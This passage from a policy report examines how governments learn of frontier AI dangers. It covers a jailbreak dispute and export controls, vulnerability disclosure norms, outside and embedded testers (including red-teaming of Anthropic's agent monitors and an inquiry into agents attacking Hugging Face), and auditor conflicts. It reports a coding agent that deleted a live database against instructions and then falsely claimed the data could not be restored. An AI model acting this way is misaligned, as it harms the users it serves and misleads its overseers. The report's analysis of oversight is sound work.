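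The answer affects how to read the warning. A company that volunteers a warning has judged the finding worth an official's time, which is some evidence that the finding is important, whereas a company answering an official's question would probably pass on whatever it had found, large or small.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often attacked Anthropic in public, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. An unnamed official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real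 issue." Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei directly that it was a bad decision.

People close to Anthropic, also unnamed, deny that it refused. They say the first call came with a deadline but no details, and that the company was always willing to resolve the problem. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

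Both sides may still be describing the same conversation. They agree that officials wanted Fable offline and that Amodei argued the jailbreak was too narrow to justify that. Anthropic's fix was ready only by June 30, eighteen days later, so a demand to fix the model or withdraw it within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic refused to withdraw the model until the letter forced it to. The evidence that it would also have refused to work on a fix is one adviser's post and several anonymous remarks.

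### How serious was the finding?

Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon," according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic's account is much milder. On June 12 the company wrote that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic accepted that the technique had got past a safeguard,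 but said the blocked behavior fell within a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's paper and went further than Anthropic. "It's not a jailbreak," Moussouris wrote on X, in a post quoted by Ma (2026) in *'It's not a jailbreak'*. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the researchers had only obtained the kind of help that defenders need every day, and that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris is the best outside witness available, but not a perfectly neutral one, because Anthropic chose whom to show the paper to and Moussouris had spent years negotiating to keep defensive security work free of export controls.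 Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying for this opinion.

Anthropic's argument is stronger. It named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's paper could check the result, while the officials have offered only descriptions. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of the government's opinion, but Commerce lifted the controls the same day.

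The officials' best argument is that Amazon had found a way past part of Fable's safeguards within two days, so larger gaps might soon be found too. Anthropic itself had said that the abilities behind those safeguards were too dangerous for the public. Anthropic could reply that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours on testing before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

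Nearly every model has narrow jailbreaks, so finding one is little evidence that a model's safeguards are weak. If testers could find one in 95% of models with sound safeguards and in all models with weak ones, the likelihood ratio would be 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05. Finding one would then raise a 5% estimate that the safeguards are weak to only 5.2%. Officials should give more weight to evidence that the jailbreak gave users something they could not get from other models. Amazon's researchers could not have shown this with the tests Moussouris describes, because they ran them only on Anthropic's models Fable, Mythos and Opus.

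According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent about concerns over the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. If so, his warning was broader than the government's order, which applied to only one company.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

A separate worry may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. On June 13 Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Albergotti relied on one unnamed person and could not establish how the White House had learned of this, which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. In Fortune, Nolan summarized Albergotti's Semafor article as saying that the group used Amazon's jailbreak,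 but the article mentions only access to Mythos, so the claim about the jailbreak should carry little weight.

The episode Albergotti described may well be one that the White House recounted to Axios, though no source connects the two. The White House said that a few weeks earlier it had threatened Anthropic with export controls, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post identified the company as a South Korean telecommunications firm. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the firm's access promptly and without being threatened. The firm named in other news reports has denied any link with China.

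The dispute had already damaged trust. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* inferred from the Post's reporting that the order may have been ready in advance. If so, Amazon's warning gave the government an occasion to do what it already wanted to do, and the speed of the response is weak evidence of how strong the warning was.

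### How Commerce made the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's warning but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. This account is hard to reconcile with the reports that Commerce agencies had approved Fable days earlier and that CAISI later praised the original safeguards.

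Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but Commerce instead used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license. Commerce often sends such letters to chipmakers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein found its legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground."

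The procedure left out the departments most likely to ask whether other models could do the same thing. A Defense Department review might not have been impartial, because the department was in its own dispute with Anthropic at the time, but it would have required someone outside Commerce to look at the evidence.

### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Amazon had at least four connections to Anthropic when it gave its warning, and each gave it a different reason to speak or keep quiet.

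| Amazon's role | What was at stake | Likely effect on its report |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host and reseller | Anthropic's $100 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud; sales of Claude through Bedrock | Say nothing to officials |
| Investor | At least $13 billion invested, with up to $20 billion more planned | Say nothing, or play the danger down |
| Customer and early tester | Early access to Mythos for protecting its own software | Tell Anthropic, but not outsiders |
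| Competitor | Sales of Amazon's own AI models | Report, and exaggerate |

Amazon's size also gives it two reasons to report even doubtful findings. Its servers are an obvious target for hackers, so it would suffer from an attack it had failed to warn about. It also sells cloud services to government agencies, so it would benefit from looking helpful.

Amazon's largest financial interest in the matter was its stake in Anthropic. Amazon does not disclose the size of the stake, but Fortune (2026) estimated it at $135 billion to $160 billion, based on Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Amazon had booked $16.8 billion in gains on it in the first quarter. If a government crackdown cut Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose $7 billion to $8 billion on paper. Its own models would probably not earn that much from a two-week gap in Fable's availability, so sabotage of a rival is an unlikely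 motive.

Amazon's warning would be good evidence that it was sincerely worried if Jassy had expected the crackdown. Herrera and Nolan could not establish that he did, though he would almost certainly have known about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. If he mentioned the problem in passing and expected officials only to ask for a fix, he was risking little, and the warning is weaker evidence of how worried Amazon was. It could then have come from ordinary caution or from a wish to be useful to the Treasury.

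Amazon's interests partly offset each other, and weighing them doesn't show whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Officials can use motive to decide how urgently to check a report. Amazon's investment in Anthropic was a reason not to dismiss the warning as a competitor's attack, and its competition with Anthropic and its government business were reasons not to act on the warning without checking it. But the evidence on whether the warning was right came from running the same tasks on other models, which officials could have asked CAISI to do whatever Amazon's motives were.

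### How security researchers report flaws

Software engineers have debated for decades how to disclose security flaws. Publishing a flaw immediately gives attackers a head start, but a researcher who tells only the maker may wait years for a repair. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, which gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. When the deadline passes, the finder publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists.

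Two organizations' periods are widely known. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that works with the US government, normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, allows 90 days, and if the maker finishes in time it usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. When attackers are already using a flaw, it allows only seven days. Amazon cannot have told Anthropic about Fable before June 9, so each rule gives an earliest date for going wider:

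| Rule | Time for the maker | Earliest date for telling others |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, flaw already in use by attackers | 7 days | June 16 |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | July 24 |
| Project Zero, ordinary flaw | 90 days | September 7 |
| Amazon's actual conduct | 2 days at most | June 11 |

Amazon followed the first part of the procedure by going to Anthropic first, but it skipped the second, since two days is much shorter than any of these periods, including the emergency one. Anthropic had its new classifier ready by June 30, so the CERT/CC period would have been long enough. If someone had confirmed that a Chinese group was using the jailbreak, the seven-day rule would have applied, and Anthropic would probably have missed the deadline.

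The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amazon, however. These deadlines exist mainly to keep flaws from attackers until a fix is ready, and Amazon told officials privately, without revealing anything to attackers. CERT/CC may also warn its government sponsors and threatened operators of critical infrastructure before it publishes. A company that believes a model threatens the banking system has a reasonable case for telling the Treasury early.

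One reason to give AI developers less time than software makers is that Anthropic can change Fable's classifiers on its own servers and protect everyone at once, while a software company must write a patch and then wait for millions of customers to install it. However, a software patch usually fixes a flaw permanently. A new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique, and someone will find another, so it only makes sense to set AI developers a deadline for reducing a particular weakness.

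Amazon departed further from good practice in whom it told and how. Under coordinated disclosure, a technical coordinator receives the flaw, a description and a date by which the maker should respond, but Bessent got a phone call from a chief executive. Project Zero has a better model. Since 2025 it has announced within a week of each report which company it told, about which product, and when the deadline falls, while withholding the technical details. Amazon could have told CAISI the same things about Fable on June 11, and officials would have known that a fix was under way and whom to ask about it.

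A developer that expects its partners to go to officials within two days may also stop giving them early access or become warier of discussing weaknesses with them, which would make later reports harder. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly warned in a post on X, reported by Ma, that AI companies might be less inclined to discuss potential vulnerabilities with the government.

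In June there was also no shared measure of a jailbreak's severity. Security staff rate software flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, so a software maker and an official who disagree about a flaw can at least use the same scale. After the dispute, Anthropic drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a program through which researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable. The draft has five levels, from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones. The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors.

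Based on Anthropic's test results, the June jailbreak would score 0. That score is probably right, but Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale soon after losing its models over this question, and the rule that produces the 0 is the same argument it had made to the White House. Reviewers can raise a score when they think the formula understates the danger but can never lower it, which limits how far a developer could skew the scores in its favor. It would still be better for someone other than the developer to do the scoring. The US government's database of software flaws, for example, has often published its own ratings beside the makers'.

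## Outside testers paid or admitted by developers

Anthropic's best evidence about the June jailbreak came from its own tests. The same results would have been more credible from outside testers with no stake in them. Outside testers are people or organizations that examine a model, or the developer's safety practices, with the developer's consent. They usually know more about models than officials do, and a developer can give them access to parts of the company that cloud hosts can't see. But the developer sets the terms of their work, and those terms largely determine how much of what they learn reaches a government.

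### Who the testers are

Several of the best-known testers are nonprofits. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, SecureBio tests whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and Redwood Research studies how to control a model that may be working against its developer. Others are businesses, such as Irregular, which specializes in hacking. Developers also hire freelance red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it offered to pay them and told them that projects often involved confidentiality agreements.

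The work ranges from a few days of prompting to a long stay in the developer's offices. In the first half of 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself, and sent a staff member to work inside Anthropic.

Developers mostly decide whether outside testing happens. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible," as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate." The main exception so far is the European Code of Practice, which generally expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators.

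### Access and time

A good test of a model's abilities, such as whether it can break into a company's network, needs a version with few or no safeguards, which some developers supply. The version meant for customers may refuse, and the tester then learns only that the safeguards stopped one approach, not what the model could do without them. It also helps to read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, because the notes may show whether it failed through inability or held back on purpose.

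Most testers reach the model through an API, which lets them send requests and read the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats this "black-box" access, for at least twenty business days, as the minimum under the European Code, and rates it as enough only for basic assurance. Testers with this access will probably find only obvious weaknesses, because they know little about the model and have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of even worse terms, including "razor-thin" deadlines and developers limiting what testers can learn about a model.

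Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. Two competent testers with different access can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to show such differences. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, so for now an official who reads that outsiders tested a model should assume that the developer could have misled the testers.

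### Confidentiality and publication

Brundage and colleagues write that developers give outside testers access to nonpublic information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers also have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and testers inside a company may pick up trade secrets. Developers therefore usually want to read a draft before publication. Letting them correct factual errors does little harm, but letting them remove passages can do a lot if they alone decide what counts as sensitive. Some contracts might also include what Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause, which would let the developer stop publication altogether.

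An exit clause would mislead the public even if every tester were honest. Suppose testers carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 30 of them, and developers block half of the bad reports and none of the good ones. The public then sees 85 reports, and only 15 of them, about 18%, describe a serious problem, compared with 30% of all the reviews. A developer can create the same distortion without blocking any reports if it commissions reviews only when it expects good results.

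The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum's position is that testers should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Under these conditions, a developer can still pay a tester an ordinary fee if the amount is the same whatever the tester finds.

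Governments have done less to set terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in July. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming or tests of AI agents, which are the tests most likely to reveal something a government urgently needs to know. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to flag possible conflicts of interest.

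### Whether a government hears about it

In California and the European Union, a tester that finds the model can break into the network has no duty to tell the government, because the duty to report falls on developers. The tester's confidentiality agreement determines whether it may do so. Under a strict agreement, telling an official would breach the contract unless a whistleblower law applied.

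Testers' findings can still reach governments in two other ways, both of which depend on the developer. The tester can publish them if the developer allows it, but this can be slow. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face appeared on August 26, 44 days after the period it covered, whereas California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. The developer can also pass the findings on itself. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of what outside evaluators did, and the European Code asks signatories to send the AI Office any available reports by their evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

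A court can also force disclosure. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. But someone has to know that a report exists before they can demand it.

Probably very few testing contracts include an agreed route to a government, but the exact number is unknown because the contracts are private. Charnock and colleagues found that METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for raising unresolved concerns with anyone. METR also describes no route to a government in its account of the work at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues discuss reports to a government only as something for future contracts.

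### Testers inside the company

In an embedded assessment, testers get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually working in its offices. They can study how the company uses and supervises its own models, which is hardest for a government to learn from outside.

METR carried out the first assessment in March 2026. According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one staff member, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and Anthropic's staff answered questions throughout. Rein found several gaps in the monitoring, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes it in unusual detail. Two METR researchers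 and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 2026 | July 29 to August 16, 2026 |
| People and time | One person, three weeks | Three people, six days |
| Subject | Some of the systems for monitoring the company's own agents | The behavior of agents during one attack |
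| Not covered or not seen | The company's other monitoring and security systems | The main model; direct access to infrastructure data; OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes |
| Public account | Short statement in March, main findings in May | Report on August 26, after OpenAI's redactions |

Both investigations were small. Rein's three weeks amount to about 15 working days, fewer than the European Code recommends for testing a single model from outside, and the OpenAI investigation took 18 person-days. Charnock and colleagues point out that Rein's public findings do not cover whether, or how quickly, Anthropic's staff review the alerts that its monitors raise. Those alerts are of little use if nobody reads them in time. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a copy, with passages removed.

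At OpenAI, the investigators depended on the company for their evidence. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search the company's infrastructure data themselves. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. METR says OpenAI's openness greatly strengthened the report, which is surely true. But OpenAI could have refused to supply the larger collection, and the report would then have been based on the smaller one.

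The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 70 per person per day, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught some of these agents' mistakes, expected it had missed others, and could not rule out that some agents had lied.

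OpenAI and the investigators also agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR had set out what outside investigations of such incidents should cover, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed scope left out several of those topics, including whether the attack was part of a pattern and how the agents' behavior had arisen in training, and it also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Of the questions that Arnold and Llerena thought an official would ask, the scope covered only the one about the model's instructions and incentives.

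Neither assessment gave a government early warning. In the OpenAI case, the victim had gone to the FBI before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. The investigators usefully explained an event that was already public, but testers can give warning only if they are brought in before an event happens.

### Seven choices, and the one that matters most to governments

Companies have since promised outside evaluators longer stays. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them with "ongoing access," including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues list seven questions to settle in such arrangements and recommend an answer to each.

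| Question | Options | Recommended starting point |
|---|---|---|
| What do testers examine? | Monitoring of the company's agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | At least these three |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or permanently | Permanently |
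| When do they come? | When the developer likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra inquiries after serious incidents |
| On what terms? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | All four agreed in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
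| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board |

Charnock and colleagues make ambitious proposals on access and publication but a cautious one on escalation. Testers would take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would report to a government only in exceptional cases, after the company's own bodies had failed to act. The contract would specify when a tester could report, to whom, and how to handle sensitive evidence. The proposal is cautious because developers admit testers voluntarily and may turn away those who can report them.

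That is a real danger, but going first to management, then to the board and only then to the government could be slow. Until testers have a permanent presence at a company, they may learn whether it has fixed a problem only on their next visit. If they come every three months, they might find a weakness on one visit, learn on the next that management has not fixed it, and learn on the third that the board has not acted either. The government would hear six months after the discovery.

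A narrower clause would avoid much of this delay. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let testers report to a government only in cases such as possible legal violations or imminent threats to safety. A contract could go further and let testers skip the internal steps and report directly anything the law already requires the developer to report, such as life-threatening incidents under SB 53. A company that intends to comply would lose almost nothing by allowing this.

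Charnock and colleagues support their case with precedents from other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest banks. These precedents show that outsiders can work inside a company for years without exposing its secrets. They are weaker support for voluntary admission, because the inspectors work for the government. The plant cannot choose them or send them away, and they report their findings to the regulator.

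### Audits that the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers, from 2028, to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with the part of the law on safety frameworks. "Retain" ordinarily means that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Each developer also writes its own framework, including its approach to using outside assessors, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass.

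California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813, which lets an agency designate independent verification organizations to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. These organizations must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would combine the two ideas by having organizations licensed through the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months. Because assessors could lose their licenses, they would have to satisfy officials as well as the developers.

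Kalkar and colleagues think that lawmakers and companies are moving ahead before anyone has worked out how these organizations should operate. They mainly object that developers largely control what testers assess, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. A developer can restrict what even unpaid testers report, and nothing obliges it to invite any. Testers it pays have a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedded assessments will make both arrangements seem normal, and they say disputes over publication have already begun. They also note that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

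Kalkar and her co-authors belong to evaluation groups that would gain from a different system, but their description fits the work at OpenAI well. It fits METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) less well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied nonpublic information for that report and did not insist on approving the text, though METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

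Kalkar's criticism is compatible with the case for embedding. Testers who work inside a company see more but also depend more on their host, so who can end the arrangement matters at least as much as the quality of the access.

### Does paying the tester bend the result?

Many assessors are small organizations that can come to depend on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Measuring whether this dependence changes what they report is hard, because it requires a second verdict on the same model from a tester working under different terms. Researchers have made such comparisons in two other industries.

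A rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with high expected fees or weak credit, where the agency had the most to gain from generous grades.

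Moody's graded the same bonds throughout, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation. The comparison shows that the grade depended partly on who paid, and in which direction payment shifted it. It does not show which grades were more accurate, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before 1974.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years and put about half of 473 factories under new rules. These rules assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample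 of the measurements, and in the second year auditors could earn more for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if all the violations they reported were real, the auditors caught only about 12% of violations. A clean report lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit only from 59% to about 56%, so it provided almost no information. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because a clean report was no longer easy to get.

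The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the common pool and how much from the random assignment or the repeat measurements. Gujarat was also an extreme case, because auditors there often charged less than proper measurements would have cost, and some were signing reports with little measurement behind them. The effect probably would not be the same size in AI testing. But it ran in the same direction as in bond rating, and a developer that hires its own AI tester chooses and pays that tester, as the Gujarat factories did with their auditors.

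The US government already depends on a similar arrangement for the cloud services it buys. Agencies rely on independent assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, a ProPublica article (Dudley, 2026), explains that the cloud companies pay these assessors. The small federal office that oversees the scheme was also an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. The article can establish a conflict of interest, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts the conflict changed. The cuts are still worrying because repeat checks were part of what worked in Gujarat, and a smaller office can do fewer of them.

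### Reputation and repeat business

Testers reply that concern for their reputations keeps them honest. Forum AI, which sells evaluations, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that its experts have spent decades building public reputations and so have too much to lose by going along with a client. The argument has some force for frontier AI because only a few organizations can do the work, officials and rival researchers read what they publish, and a tester known for flattering developers would lose the credibility its work depends on.

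The record elsewhere is less encouraging. Standard & Poor's was already old and famous in 1974, and investors could see which of its highly rated bonds defaulted, but its grades still rose when its customers changed. In Gujarat, the same four economists found that some auditors did good work even under the old rules. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), they suggest that these auditors stayed in business by letting selected factories benefit from their reputation, and that those factories then faced fewer costly penalties. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the idea that clients may pay for an auditor's good reputation.

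Reputation can also discipline testers only if someone eventually finds out who was wrong. Investors usually learn within some years whether a rated bond defaults. A danger that a tester missed in an AI model may never cause harm, or may leave traces only in the developer's private logs, and if the contract is confidential, outsiders may not know that a test took place. Reputation is therefore likely to discipline AI testers less than it disciplined rating agencies. Repeat business makes this worse, because the developer decides whom to invite back, and the officials who would benefit from a harsh report have no say.

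Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because a tester can still depend on a developer for access in much the same way as for money. METR took no fee from OpenAI for its investigation, although it did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. In a footnote, METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced judgment calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and a tester protecting its reputation might well do the same.

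Nonprofit testers may also feel some pressure to overstate dangers, because donors who worry about AI are more likely to fund groups that find them. This bias affects a report from inside a company less than a public statement, since the developer can correct errors before publication. On balance, officials should expect testers to understate findings that embarrass their hosts. A warning from a tester that hopes to return therefore deserves a lot of weight, much more than a favorable report from the same tester.

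Governments could copy most of the Gujarat scheme. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would choose the tester, and a second tester would repeat a sample of the work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organizations have the skills, and developers would object to admitting a tester they had not vetted. Repeat checks would be easier. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could rerun a few of an outside tester's experiments on the same version of a model, and a tester that expected this would have a reason to report its findings honestly.

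## Business customers and companies harmed by a model

Business customers and victims come across a model's dangers without looking for them, unlike outside testers, who look for them with the developer's permission. A business customer pays to use a model and may see it fail in the customer's own work. A victim is a company or person that a model harms, often one that has never dealt with the developer. The victim sees an intrusion, a damaged database or a flood of spam. Both learn what a model has done outside the laboratory, which testers can only estimate. They usually can't tell why the model did it, because the developer holds the evidence.

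### What customers can observe

A customer has its own prompts and the model's answers. If it uses the model as an agent, it should also have a log of what the agent did to the customer's files and accounts. A company that runs the same task thousands of times a day may notice within hours that a new version of the model behaves differently.

A business customer can't see how the developer trained the model or whether other customers have the same problem. Leading developers also show customers at most a summary of the model's chain of thought. The customer therefore has trouble telling a flaw in the model from a flaw in its own setup.

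A customer harmed by an AI product may not be able to tell whether the model or the product built around it was at fault. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the live database, despite instructions to change nothing. It then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin described the damage accurately on social media, but an official could not have told from his posts alone whether to contact Replit or the company that supplied the model. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so its own design was at least partly to blame, but a more careful model would not have deleted anything.

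Business customers are a fairly good source on how models behave as agents, because they give agents real work and passwords to their systems. They are a poor source on dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, because ordinary business use doesn't test them, and they notice safeguards mainly when these interfere with their work.

### Why customers keep quiet

Business contracts usually contain confidentiality clauses, and some restrict what a customer may publish about the product. Makers of database software, for example, have long forbidden customers to publish speed tests without permission. Programmers call this restriction a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. Customers who try a model before its release normally accept stricter terms. Such clauses rarely prevent a company from reporting a crime, but a model's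 failure to follow instructions is seldom a crime, and a cautious company lawyer will advise against reporting it voluntarily.

Fear of publicity probably matters more. If a bank's AI agent sends account details to the wrong people, the bank has to explain why it trusted an agent with them. Naming the model won't make that much easier to explain, and it may start a dispute with a supplier the bank still needs.

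Customers can also switch to another model. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished customers who abandon a bad product from those who stay and complain. Switching AI models is easy because it often takes a few lines of code, and resellers offer dozens of models side by side. When customers leave without complaining, the developer loses an account, but the government does not learn about the problem.

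Customers who do complain usually go to the developer, which can fix the problem, so a government learns of it only if the developer passes the information on. Amazon, a customer and early tester of Anthropic's models, was unusual in having both its own security researchers and a chief executive who talks to cabinet members.

Officials should therefore expect customers to detect few of a model's dangers. How often their reports are false alarms depends on what they send. Most complaints about models concern wrong answers, outages or prices, and many of the alarming ones will result from the customer's own mistakes. A log that shows an agent plainly working around an explicit limit deserves much more weight, because another engineer can check it.

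### What victims can observe

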